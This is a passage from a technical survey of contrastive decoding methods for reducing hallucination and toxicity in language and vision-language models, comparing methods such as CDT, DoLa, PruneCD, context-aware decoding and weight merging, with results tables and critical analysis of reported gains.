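| GPT-2 Large | 0.52 | 25.5 |
| Harmless model alone | 0.46 | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, subtracting the toxic model only | 0.19 | 52.0 |
| GPT-2 Large with both models | 0.13 | 32.4 |

Subtracting the toxic model achieves most of the reduction in toxicity but doubles the perplexity. Adding the harmless model reverses most of that increase, which is consistent with the subtraction having penalised the ordinary style of online comments.

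A test with film reviews supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues trained one model on positive reviews and another on negative ones, then tested the system on prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively. The positive model alone made 44 per cent of the continuations positive, but it tended to turn every text towards films. The full formula reached 36 per cent with lower perplexity (45.8 instead of 64.3). Subtracting only the negative model reached 4 per cent, so steering away from one kind of text evidently isn't enough to steer towards another. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the subtraction-only test used a weaker contrast (λ = 2 instead of 3.2).

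These experiments concern toxicity and sentiment, which a model can often detect from wording. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training were enough to produce a useful pair of models. False statements can have the same wording as true ones, so a pair used to steer towards factual accuracy needs some knowledge of the subject.

### Comparator-driven Decoding-Time

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators*, applied the three-model formula to hallucination. Their method, Comparator-driven Decoding-Time (CDT), gives the two specialised models separate weights:

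score = log p + β × log t − γ × log q

If β and γ differ, part of what the two models share remains in the score. The usual plausibility constraint applies.

The base model is Llama-2-7B-Chat, and both specialised models, called comparators, start from the pretrained Llama-2-7B. Yang and colleagues trained the comparators with low-rank adapters on 30,000 HaluEval examples and 10,000 general instructions, each with a true and a false response. The examples cover question answering, dialogue, summarisation and general requests. To stop the truthful comparator from overfitting, they used the gradient for the false response to alter its training questions slightly, much as RCD does for the hallucinating copy.

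Different tasks produce different errors, so each comparator has four adapters instead of one. A small network called a gate decides how much each adapter contributes:

1. Before training, the program groups the instructions into 32 clusters according to the base model's internal representation of them. The centre of each cluster is an "instruction prototype".
2. For each new input, it finds the nearest prototype.
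3. The gate reads a blend of the input and that prototype, and gives each adapter a weight. The weights add up to one.
4. The comparator adds up the adapters' outputs according to these weights.

Machine-learning researchers call this a mixture of experts. The "experts" here are the adapters inside both the truthful and the hallucination-prone comparators.

| Test | Measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Induce-then-contrast decoding | CDT |
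|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | MC1 | 37.6 | 46.3 | 50.7 |
| TruthfulQA | MC2 | 54.6 | 69.1 | 76.0 |
| TruthfulQA | MC3 | 28.1 | 41.3 | 51.0 |
| Spotting false dialogue replies | accuracy (%) | 45.1 | 47.2 | 50.2 |
| Spotting false general answers | accuracy (%) | 43.7 | 45.0 | 46.8 |
| Summarising news | FactKB | 38.8 | 70.3 | 73.7 |
| Writing dialogue replies | FactKB | 70.5 | 75.3 | 77.4 |
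| Writing general answers | FactKB | 76.4 | 83.5 | 85.8 |

FactKB is an automated score for factual consistency. CDT scores highest in every row, but its lead over simpler methods varies. On news summaries, CDT gained 34.9 points, while the original large-minus-small method gained 28.5, reaching 67.3, without a truthful model or one trained to hallucinate. On TruthfulQA, CDT's MC1 is only 0.6 points above the 50.1 that RCD reached with two models.

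The two spotting tests show no useful ability to recognise hallucinations. About half the responses in each test are false, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The F1 score on dialogue rose from 51.6 to 65.8, which Yang and colleagues emphasise, but as with POPE, always giving the same verdict can score about 67. CDT's recall of 94 per cent and precision of 51 per cent suggest that it gave the same verdict almost every time.

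Yang and colleagues also removed each comparator in turn. BERTScore compares the words in two texts by meaning, and DAE checks whether a source supports the grammatical relations in a sentence.

| Version | TruthfulQA, MC1 | Dialogue spotting, F1 | Summaries, BERTScore | General answers, DAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.6 | 51.6 | 82.5 | 50.6 |
| CDT without the hallucination-prone comparator | 39.5 | 62.1 | 85.0 | 52.1 |
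| CDT without the truthful comparator | 48.4 | 54.6 | 83.2 | 55.1 |
| Full CDT | 50.7 | 65.8 | 86.4 | 56.5 |

On TruthfulQA, the hallucination-prone comparator accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the MC1 score is barely above the base model's, whereas removing the truthful comparator lowers the score by only 2.4 points. The general answers follow the same pattern. The truthful comparator matters more for summaries, where the model must stay close to a source.

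Replacing the mixture of experts with a single adapter in each comparator lowered MC1 only from 50.7 to 48.8. This is still much higher than the 41.7 that Sheng and colleagues got when they trained one hallucinating copy on false examples from several tasks, so the mixture of experts can't be the main reason pooled data worked better here. The truthful comparator may help by cancelling the mixture of formats, but its small effect on MC1 counts against that explanation too.

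### When a small pair can steer a large model

CDT runs three models of the same size. The specialised pair can be much smaller than the base model, because the formula uses only the difference between the pair's scores. What matters is whether that difference favours the right token. For any true and false token,

new margin = base margin + λ × (truthful model's margin − hallucination-prone model's margin)

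where each margin is the true token's log-probability minus the false token's. In the Derrick Rose example the base margin is −0.18, so the base model narrowly prefers "Two". The pair's margins below are invented.

| What the small pair has learned | Truthful model's margin | Hallucination-prone model's margin | New margin, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer is "One" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.82 |
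| Nothing about this question | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.18 |
| The right answer is "Two" | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.18 |

Small models that don't know the answer leave the error in place, and if they are wrong about the answer, their training to tell truth from falsehood makes the result worse. A small pair should therefore transfer general habits, such as questioning a false premise, more reliably than particular facts.

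*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* illustrates this division of labour with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model favours places as answers, but not the right place in particular. The large pretrained model favours the right city over the wrong one, but also gives his year of birth a high probability. Adding the difference between the small fine-tuned model's scores and those of its pretrained version to the large model's scores carries over the habit of answering the question. This removes the year and keeps the large model's preference for the right city. Across three model families, the large model's pretraining gave this combination nearly 70 per cent of the factuality gain from replacing the small fine-tuned model with a large fine-tuned one.

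*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* steered the pretrained Llama-2-70B with the difference between Llama-2-7B-Chat and the pretrained 7B model. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 53.9 to 85.1 per cent, compared with 79.6 per cent for Meta's 70B chat model. But the 7B chat model alone scored 81.3 per cent, so most of the improvement came from answering like a chat model. In the 13B version, the words whose probability rose most came from phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". A base model that has already had chat training would probably gain much less.

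The same paper also tested whether steering could transfer new facts. The researchers trained a 7B model on news articles retrieved for the test questions, which raised its accuracy on recent events from 28.4 to 37.2 per cent. They then used the difference between the 7B model before and after training to steer GPT-3.5, whose accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent. Some knowledge transferred, but the gain was only about a quarter as large, even though the training articles had been chosen for the test. In programming, a specialised 7B pair raised the pretrained 13B model from 33.7 to 65.7 per cent on one benchmark, but the 7B specialist scored 68.9 per cent by itself, so there was no reason to involve the larger model.

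### DSCC-HS: two one-billion-weight proxies

Zheng (2025), in *DSCC-HS*, trained a small pair specifically for factuality. The base model is Qwen3-8B, with about eight billion weights, and both proxies start from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with about one billion. Training takes four steps:

1. Zheng starts from FELM, a dataset of model responses that people have marked as factual or not, and adds reworded questions, false versions of true answers, and questions from a common-sense test. GPT-4o-mini writes most of the additions.
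2. The hallucinating proxy learns to give false answers after the instruction "Please provide a fictional or untrue answer". Its weights then stay fixed.
3. The factual proxy trains through low-rank adapters, with an instruction to answer truthfully.
4. After each pass through the data, Zheng measures how often the factual proxy's answers exactly match the right ones and keeps the best version. Steps 3 and 4 run for three rounds.

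The loss in step 3 compares both proxies with the original one-billion-weight model:

loss = ‖original − factual‖² − ‖original − hallucinating‖²

Each term is the squared distance between two sets of logits. The original model and the hallucinating proxy are both fixed, so the second term is a constant and has no effect on training. Minimising the first term pulls the factual proxy towards the original model, although the paper describes the loss as pushing it away, in the opposite direction to the hallucinating proxy. The correct answer doesn't appear in the loss and is used only when Zheng selects the best version in step 4. Unless the code differs from the equation, it is hard to see how this training could teach the factual proxy to be more factual.

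During generation, the program adds the difference between the proxies' logits to Qwen's, with λ = 1. Llama and Qwen have different vocabularies, so it adjusts only the tokens that appear in both. The result therefore depends on the absolute size of the logits. For example, adding 2 to all the factual proxy's logits would multiply the odds of every shared token against every unshared one by e², or about 7.4. Subtracting log-probabilities instead would avoid this, but unshared tokens would still get no correction.

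| Version | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no steering | 27.4 | 31.7 |
| Steered by two identical, untrained proxies | 38.2 | 36.8 |
| Factual proxy writing alone | 41.0 | 39.0 |
| Steered by the factual proxy minus the untrained model | 44.7 | 41.1 |
| Steered by the factual proxy minus the hallucinating proxy | 49.8 | 46.5 |

The second row should be identical to the first, because two identical proxies given the same text produce identical logits, so their difference is zero and Qwen's scores don't change. Yet the reported accuracy is 10.7 points higher, nearly half of the full 22.4-point gain. Something other than the contrast must differ between the two rows, perhaps the prompt, the decoding settings or the scoring. The third row is also surprising, because a model with one billion weights wrote more accurate biographies than one with eight billion.

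The missing control is a run of unsteered Qwen3-8B through the same program as the steered versions. If the second row is the proper baseline, the gains shrink to 11.7 points on TruthfulQA and 9.7 on FActScore. A pair trained on text unrelated to truth would test whether the remaining gains come from factual content. Repeated training runs would show how much the scores vary by chance. Refusals don't explain the higher FActScore, since the system responded to 99.0 per cent of prompts with steering and 98.4 per cent without.

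When the model wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA questions, steering raised the share of truthful answers from 30.8 to 52.1 per cent. DoLa, which needs no specialised models, reached 51.7 per cent in the same test. So even if one accepts the baseline, these results give little reason to train a pair of specialised models for free-form answers.

### Subtracting weights instead of scores

When all the models share an architecture and a starting point, a program can combine their weights once instead of combining their scores at every token. Write W₀ for the base model's weights, W₊ for those of a copy trained on faithful text and W₋ for those of a copy trained on hallucinated text. Researchers have used two versions:

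- Task-vector negation: W = W₀ − λ × (W₋ − W₀)
- Contrastive parameter ensembling (CaPE): W = W₀ + λ × (W₊ − W₋)

Task-vector negation can be written as (1 + λ) × W₀ − λ × W₋, which has the same form as the two-model formula for scores. CaPE corresponds to the three-model formula. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the logits change roughly in proportion, and merging the weights gives approximately the same scores as running the models separately and combining their scores. The approximation gets worse as the changes or λ grow.

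*CaPE* started with BART models that summarise news and fine-tuned copies of them on the cleanest and noisiest parts of the training data. The version with the best overall balance raised the share of summaries with no unsupported grammatical relation from 34.8 to 40.6 per cent on XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries, and from 75.0 to 83.0 per cent on the longer CNN/DailyMail summaries. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell by less than half a point on both.

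Human judges saw a smaller difference. They rated 19 per cent of the summaries more faithful than the base model's and 14 per cent less faithful on XSum, and 6 per cent more and 2 per cent less faithful on CNN/DailyMail. A copy trained only on clean data did about as well on XSum, with 41.4 per cent of summaries free of unsupported relations, but less well on CNN/DailyMail, with 80.4 per cent. So most of the benefit may come from the clean data, and the subtraction adds to it only in some settings. Raising λ to 1 on XSum increased the share of summaries free of unsupported relations to 48.8 per cent but lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.8 points.

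Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023) compared both weight methods with DExperts decoding in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*. They trained a multilingual model to summarise English news and applied it to Chinese, Spanish, Hindi, Turkish, Vietnamese and French. They made the specialised versions by training the model further on the most and least faithful examples. An automatic classifier scored the summaries for faithfulness, and each result is an average over three training runs.

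The outcome depended on which saved version of each model was used. The table gives averages over the six languages, first for the versions with the best faithfulness on validation data and then for those with the best ROUGE-1. "New pairs" is the percentage of word pairs in the summary that don't occur in the article, so a low figure indicates copying.

| Method | Faithfulness | ROUGE-1 | New pairs | Faithfulness | ROUGE-1 | New pairs |
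|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *Chosen for faithfulness* | | | *Chosen for ROUGE-1* | | |
| Base model | 33.1 | 24.8 | 25.7 | 30.8 | 22.9 | 33.7 |
| Task-vector negation | 34.4 | 24.6 | 22.4 | 35.4 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CaPE | 33.2 | 24.8 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| DExperts decoding | 33.1 | 24.8 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 22.9 | 33.7 |

Task-vector negation had the highest average faithfulness under both rules, partly because it copied more. Its worst result was on Chinese summaries under the second rule, where new pairs fell from 28.2 to 10.0 per cent, ROUGE-1 fell from 28.0 to 19.6, and faithfulness fell slightly despite the extra copying. CaPE was the only method to improve both faithfulness and ROUGE-1 under the second rule, but it hardly changed either under the first. Qiu and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best.

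The comparison is not informative about DExperts decoding because the steering seems to have been almost inactive, as it would be if λ were close to zero. Under the first rule, the ROUGE-1 of DExperts decoding equals the base model's to two decimal places in every language, and its faithfulness differs by at most 0.03.

The practical advantage of merging is speed, since DExperts decoding runs three models at every token and merging leaves only one to run. *CaPE* reports no increase in generation time and at most 14 per cent more training time. However, merging requires access to the weights, and the expert and anti-expert can't be smaller than the base model because their weight matrices must be the same size. Changing λ requires merging again. The unmodified base model also no longer runs, so its probabilities aren't available for the plausibility constraint.

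### Replacing the second model with a classifier

A classifier that judges whether text is faithful can also steer the base model. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, combined a language model's probabilities with the output of such a classifier, which they call a text critic. The task is to turn structured data into sentences, and the critic assesses whether the text so far matches the data. Bayes' rule gives the basic form of this kind of steering:

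new probability ∝ base probability × critic's probability that the text, including the new token, is faithful

If a database lists a restaurant as Italian, for example, the critic should give a low probability to text that calls it French. The critic learns from the language model's own training data and artificial mismatches, so it needs no newly labelled examples. Lango and Dušek report improvements over the unsteered model on the WebNLG and OpenDialKG benchmarks. Both measure faithfulness to supplied data, so the results don't show that a critic could judge facts without a source.

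A critic is trained directly to tell truthful text from hallucinated text, whereas a pair of language models expresses this distinction only through their relative probabilities. It is unclear which works better for reducing hallucination. In their toxicity experiments, Liu and colleagues compared the three-model formula with GeDi, which uses a language model's scores to estimate the probability that a text is toxic. The three-model formula did better, with a 0.13 chance of toxic text and a perplexity of 32.4, compared with 0.22 and 60.0 for GeDi. This is only indirect evidence, because GeDi has no separately trained classifier.

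The two approaches also differ in how much computation they need. A language model scores every possible next token in a single run, but a critic that judges text has to assess each candidate continuation separately. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, using a critic is practical only for a short list of candidates, such as those that pass the plausibility constraint.

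## Making the model its own hallucination-prone counterpart without training

The methods so far need a second model or a classifier, which usually means extra training. The second set of scores can also come from the base model itself, run again with some of its layers, some of its attention heads, part of the prompt, or detail in an image missing or damaged. This damaged run replaces the hallucination-prone model in the same formula. The difference between the runs measures how much the missing part contributed to each token's score, and the subtraction exaggerates that contribution. This makes text more factual only if the missing part supplies the facts.

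Two runs of one model share a vocabulary and differ in fewer irrelevant ways than two separate models. When Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) subtracted LLaMA-7B from LLaMA-33B in *DoLa*, the share of TruthfulQA questions answered with "I have no comment" rose from 38 to 63 per cent. The prompt mentioned this reply, and the researchers suspect that the larger model was better at following instructions and that the subtraction amplified this difference.

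### Removing layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA-7B), and each layer revises the list of numbers it receives from the one below. The model normally converts only the last layer's list into logits, but it can also convert an earlier layer's list, a technique called early exit.

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", subtracts early-exit scores from the final layer's scores. Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while "Olympia" becomes more probable in the upper layers, so the subtraction favours "Olympia". When LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, whereas words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers. The researchers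 infer that the upper layers add factual knowledge.

At each token, DoLa takes three steps:

1. It computes next-token probabilities from the final layer and from every second layer in a chosen range, such as the upper half of the stack.
2. It picks the early layer whose distribution differs most from the final one. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.
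3. It applies the plausibility constraint with α = 0.1 and scores the remaining tokens by log p(final) − log p(early).

This score is the ratio alone, which is equivalent to an unlimited λ. Chuang and colleagues also penalise repeated words when the model writes freely, because the contrast sometimes made it repeat sentences.

| Measure | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
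| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.6 → 32.2 | 28.3 → 28.9 | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.8 → 31.1 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 58.6 → 62.2 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 72.2 → 72.4 |
| Free answers, truthful (%) | 30.4 → 42.1 | 38.8 → 48.8 | 62.5 → 56.4 | 50.2 → 54.3 |
| Free answers, truthful and informative (%) | 26.9 → 40.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 34.8 → 49.2 |
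| Free answers, declined (%) | 2.9 → 0.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

With DoLa, MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points, but MC1 rose by more than one point only for the smallest model. For the larger models, DoLa seldom moved the best true answer above the false ones. When writing its own answers, the 33B model gave fewer truthful ones with DoLa than without it. Its combined score still improved because it declined far fewer questions.

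The difference between layers isolates whatever the upper layers add, which can include a popular misconception. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation learned in training. They also found that contrasting layers did not improve factuality in a small GPT-2 model, which they attribute to small models not storing distinct knowledge in different layers.

The gains disappeared on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that applying DoLa to it lowered MC1 from 39.4 to 39.1 or 38.7, depending on the range of layers. The share of free-form answers that were both truthful and informative fell by about a point.

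Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *PruneCD*. They measured the entropy of the distributions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced on 1,000 TriviaQA prompts. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. It averaged 1.37 for the full model and 11.75 for the early exit. The maximum for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is about 11.76 (ln 128,000), so the early exit gave practically all tokens the same probability. On average, only 0.43 of its top 25 tokens were among the full model's top 25.

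Subtracting a uniform distribution lowers every token's score by the same amount, so it can't change the tokens' ranking. DoLa's selection rule worsens this problem because the layer that differs most from the final one tends to be the least developed. On TruthfulQA, the rule selected layer 16 when limited to the upper half of the layers and layer 0 when limited to the lower half.

PruneCD skips several middle layers instead and lets the remaining ones run to the end. The resulting distribution had an entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. Yu and colleagues choose the layers as follows:

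1. They keep as candidates the half of the layers whose removal least increases perplexity on ordinary text, so that skipping them does little harm to fluency.
2. They remove each candidate in turn and measure MC1 on TruthfulQA.
3. They skip the layers whose removal lowered MC1 most, between three and eight of them in the 8B model.

The method scores each token as log p − c × log q, where p is the token's probability under the full model and q is its probability under the pruned run. When c is below 1, this ranks tokens in the same order as the standard formula with λ = c/(1 − c). For most tests c was between 0.1 and 0.3, so λ was between 0.11 and 0.43. For TruthfulQA c was between 1.0 and 1.5, which gives the pruned run at least as much weight as the full model.

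| Test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Greedy decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative (%) | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K, accuracy (%) | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

The jump to 79.0 overstates the improvement. Yu and colleagues report that PruneCD's answers were often "I have no comment" followed by an explanation of the uncertainty, and the judge models rated such answers as both truthful and informative. On the two general-knowledge tests, where the model has to produce the fact, the gain was about half a point. PruneCD needs no training, but it does need labelled questions to choose its layers, and the layers that matter for popular misconceptions may not be the ones that matter for names and dates.

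DoLa's 15-point rise in the first row is odd if its contrast does almost nothing. The repetition penalty may be responsible, since the prompt contains the words "I have no comment" and penalising repeated words could discourage that reply. This would explain the rise if the greedy baseline ran without the penalty, but the paper is unclear on that point.

### Switching off attention heads

Within each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some, called retrieval heads, specialise in copying relevant words from the text. To find them, Gema and colleagues hide a piece of information in a long document and score each head by how often it copies the right tokens. Their method, DeCoRe, sets the output of the top-scoring heads to zero in a second run and subtracts that run's token scores from the base model's. The contrast strength at each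 token equals the entropy, or uncertainty, of the base model's distribution, so the correction is weak where the model is confident.

The table compares tests that supply a document with tests that rely on memory. NQ-Swap takes questions from Natural Questions, replaces the answer in each supporting document with another name, and counts the replacement as correct.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No contrast | DoLa, upper layers | DeCoRe |
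|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, FactKB | 47.6 | 48.5 | 66.1 |
| NQ-Swap, altered document | 60.6 | 61.0 | 66.1 |
| Natural Questions, with document | 69.7 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| Natural Questions, from memory | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 56.6 | 56.5 | 56.4 |

DeCoRe improved faithfulness but barely changed factual recall. A version with a fixed contrast strength raised the two recall scores by less than half a point. This fits the role of the masked heads, which retrieve information from the supplied text. The difference between the masked and unmasked runs therefore isolates the use of that text, and when a question comes without a document, the heads have little to retrieve. Gema and colleagues suggest that retrieval heads may not play a primary role in factual recall.

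On TruthfulQA, the share of free-form answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 44.6 to 53.0 per cent for the 8B model but fell from 66.5 to 49.1 per cent for the 70B model, whose answers became much less informative.

### Removing or changing part of the prompt

If the aim is faithfulness to a document, the program can leave the model intact and take away the document. The difference between the runs is then the pointwise mutual information between document and token:

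log p(token, given the document) − log p(token, without it)

It is positive for tokens that the document makes more likely, and zero if the document has no influence.

van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used this difference to make news summaries more faithful. They found that models were less certain at the first token of a hallucinated passage than at faithful tokens, with an average entropy of 3.1 against 2.4 for a BART model. They reasoned that an uncertain model falls back on words that are common in general, so their method subtracts the document-free scores only when entropy exceeds a threshold. (Those scores came from a separately trained language model, so this is a forerunner of the single-model methods.)

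The results were mixed on two automatic measures of factual support. For BART, the first rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and the second fell from 0.232 to 0.227. For a weaker model, the first rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and the second fell from 0.221 to 0.193. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first measure more because its checker was trained on the same dataset.

In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) run one model with and without a document and contrast the two sets of scores at every token, a method they call context-aware decoding. In their example, the document states that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers "Two" because its training data is older. Subtracting the scores from the run without the document weakens this outdated answer.

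Context-aware decoding with λ = 1 raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy on NQ-Swap from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. With λ = 0.5, it raised the model's FactKB score on one-sentence news summaries from 47.7 to 66.4. On NQ-Swap with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gema and colleagues measured 74.2 per cent for context-aware decoding and 66.1 for DeCoRe. Removing the whole document appears to isolate its influence better than disabling the attention heads that retrieve information from it.

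The method can do harm when the document agrees with what the model already remembers. The right answer is then likely both with and without the document, so it gains little from the contrast, while other words in the document gain a lot. For example, a passage about the film "I Love You, Man" contains the words "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice", and the question asks who plays Zooey. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Rashida" a probability of 0.7 with the passage and 0.6 without it, and gives "Zooey" 0.2 and 0.01. With λ = 1 the scores are 0.7 × 0.7/0.6 = 0.82 for "Rashida" and 0.2 × 0.2/0.01 = 4 for "Zooey". *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B switched from "Rashida Jones" to "Zooey Rice" under context-aware decoding. Shi and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in FLAN-T5, which had been trained on Natural Questions. The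 11B version's accuracy on the unaltered documents fell from 85.5 to 82.5 per cent.

*Delta* (Huang and Chen, 2025) is designed to work on any prompt, including those without a separate document. It runs the model a second time with 70 per cent of the prompt's tokens, chosen at random, replaced by a marker that normally ends a text, and subtracts the resulting scores with λ = 0.3. If a prompt mentions a mouldy banana and the masking hides "mouldy", the second run should favour "yellow" as the banana's colour, so the subtraction favours "brown".

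They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. Without sampling, exact-match accuracy rose from 58.8 to 61.8 per cent on the first version of SQuAD and from 41.3 to 47.8 per cent on the second, which includes unanswerable questions. The whole gain on the second version came from recognising unanswerable questions, where accuracy rose from 23.6 to 38.2 per cent. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 59.1 to 57.5 per cent.

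Without sampling, Delta didn't improve scores on TriviaQA or Natural Questions, and it lowered scores by about a quarter of a point on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which supply no context. With sampling, it raised the TriviaQA score from 35.4 to 43.2 per cent, but the contrast may not be the reason. Delta also applies the plausibility constraint, which prevents sampling from drawing very unlikely tokens, and the unmodified model scored 48.3 per cent without sampling.

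Random masking hides the question and the instructions as well as the evidence, so the difference mixes all their effects. Context-aware decoding has a smaller version of this problem, because removing a passage also means rewriting the instruction that refers to it. Lee and colleagues separate the two with factorized contrastive decoding. One extra run keeps the passage but reverses the instruction, telling the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge. The other keeps the instruction but substitutes a passage from a different question. With p for the full prompt,

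score = log p + λ₁ × (log p − log p with reversed instruction) + λ₂ × (log p − log p with other passage)

They measured how much each change lowered the log-probability of the model's own answers. Across six models, the median effect of changing the passage was 22 times that of reversing the instruction. The instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory. When the two agreed, the instruction's effect was 59 per cent smaller, while the passage's was only 31 per cent smaller. A strong contrast on the instruction should therefore disturb ordinary questions less than one on the passage, and they set λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5. Most other refinements of context-aware decoding keep the single comparison and vary its strength.

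| Method, average of six models | Passage contradicts memory | Passage agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Other passage only | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Reversed instruction only | 66.0 | 74.7 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |

On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding wrongly answered 7.1 per cent of the questions that sampling got right, and the factorized version wrongly answered 3.7 per cent. Telling the models to follow the passage even when it contradicted their own knowledge raised the NQ-Swap score from 56.9 to 60.3, and adding the contrast raised it further to 66.8.

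In the middle column, models score higher for repeating false statements. One altered passage names Paige O'Hara as the actor who played Captain Phasma in a "Star Wars" film. With ordinary sampling, the model named the real actor, Gwendoline Christie, and was marked wrong. With factorized contrastive decoding, it answered "Paige O'Hara" and was marked right. The method makes a model more faithful to the passage, which makes it less factual whenever the passage is wrong. Lee and colleagues advise anyone whose system retrieves passages from sources they don't control to check those passages first.

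### Degrading the image or misleading the instruction

Vision-language models have a similar conflict between an image and what usually appears in text. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, add random noise to the image for the second run. In their example of a picture of a black banana, "black" becomes less probable as the noise increases, while the usual colours, "yellow" and "green", become more probable. Noise also made the models more likely to invent objects that are common in the training images or that often appear with an object in the picture, such as those usually found near a dining table.

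Visual contrastive decoding subtracts the model's scores for the noisy image, which isolates what the clear image contributes. As with documents, an answer that is likely in both runs gains little, such as "yellow" for an ordinary banana. The noisy run still gets grammar and common sense right, as a small amateur model does, so Leng and colleagues keep the plausibility constraint. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, their method raised F1 on POPE by up to 7.4 points over ordinary sampling.

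Other methods degrade the image differently. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes one that removes the image and another that compares different fields of view. *Instruction-Aligned Visual Attention for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) hides only the parts of the image relevant to the question. This is more targeted than adding noise, but it depends on identifying the relevant parts correctly.

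Instruction contrastive decoding keeps the image unchanged and adds a misleading prefix to the instruction. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), these prefixes, especially negative ones, made models hallucinate more. The method subtracts the scores produced with the prefix from those produced without it. The prefix works partly by disrupting a component that processes the instruction while extracting information from the image. Without this component, the prefix could act only through the language model, so the size of its effect may depend on the architecture. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) disputes that contrastive methods reduce object hallucination at all.

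### Compared with a trained hallucinating copy

None of these methods needs a collection of false statements or any fine-tuning, and the second run can't pick up the format or tone of a training set. But a trained copy has examples of the errors it is supposed to make, while a damaged run may make different errors or only flatten the distribution. The subtraction can correct an error only if the second run favours the wrong answer more strongly than the base model does, so merely flattening the distribution leaves the error in place.

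In the few direct comparisons, training a hallucination-prone copy worked better than the methods that need no training. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting the output of a model prompted to give false information barely changed MC1, while using a trained copy raised it substantially. On images, a noisy run helped much less than the copy that Lyu and colleagues trained on the model's own errors.

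The untrained methods work best when the source of the right answer is easy to remove. Deleting a document reliably removes its contents, but nobody knows as precisely where a model stores a minor politician's birthplace, so choosing which layers or heads to disable for factual recall involves guesswork. PruneCD reduces the guesswork by testing which layers lower the TruthfulQA score when removed, but a lower score doesn't show that the pruned model makes the same errors as the full model. A more direct check would take questions the full model gets wrong and count how often the damaged run prefers the same wrong answer by a wide enough margin.

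## Contrast strength, tuning and running cost

Every method covered so far has settings to choose, and the best values differ between tests. Some methods compute the contrast strength λ automatically at each token, but they still contain other constants. Contrastive decoding also slows generation because each token needs a second model run.

### What there is to set

The main choices are:

- the contrast strength λ
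- the plausibility threshold α
- the sampling temperature, and sometimes a separate temperature for the second model
- what to damage, if the second run uses the same model (which layers or heads, how much noise, what share of the prompt)
- how to train the second model, if there is one (the data, the learning rate, the number of passes and any constants in the loss)

Some of these settings have the same effect. Waldendorf, Haddow and Birch (2024), in *Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Machine Translation Models*, studied translations that become detached from the source sentence. For the second run, they used the same model but cut its attention to the source sentence to a hundredth. They scored tokens by log p − γ log q with γ = 0.5, which is equivalent to λ = 1, and also varied the second run's temperature.

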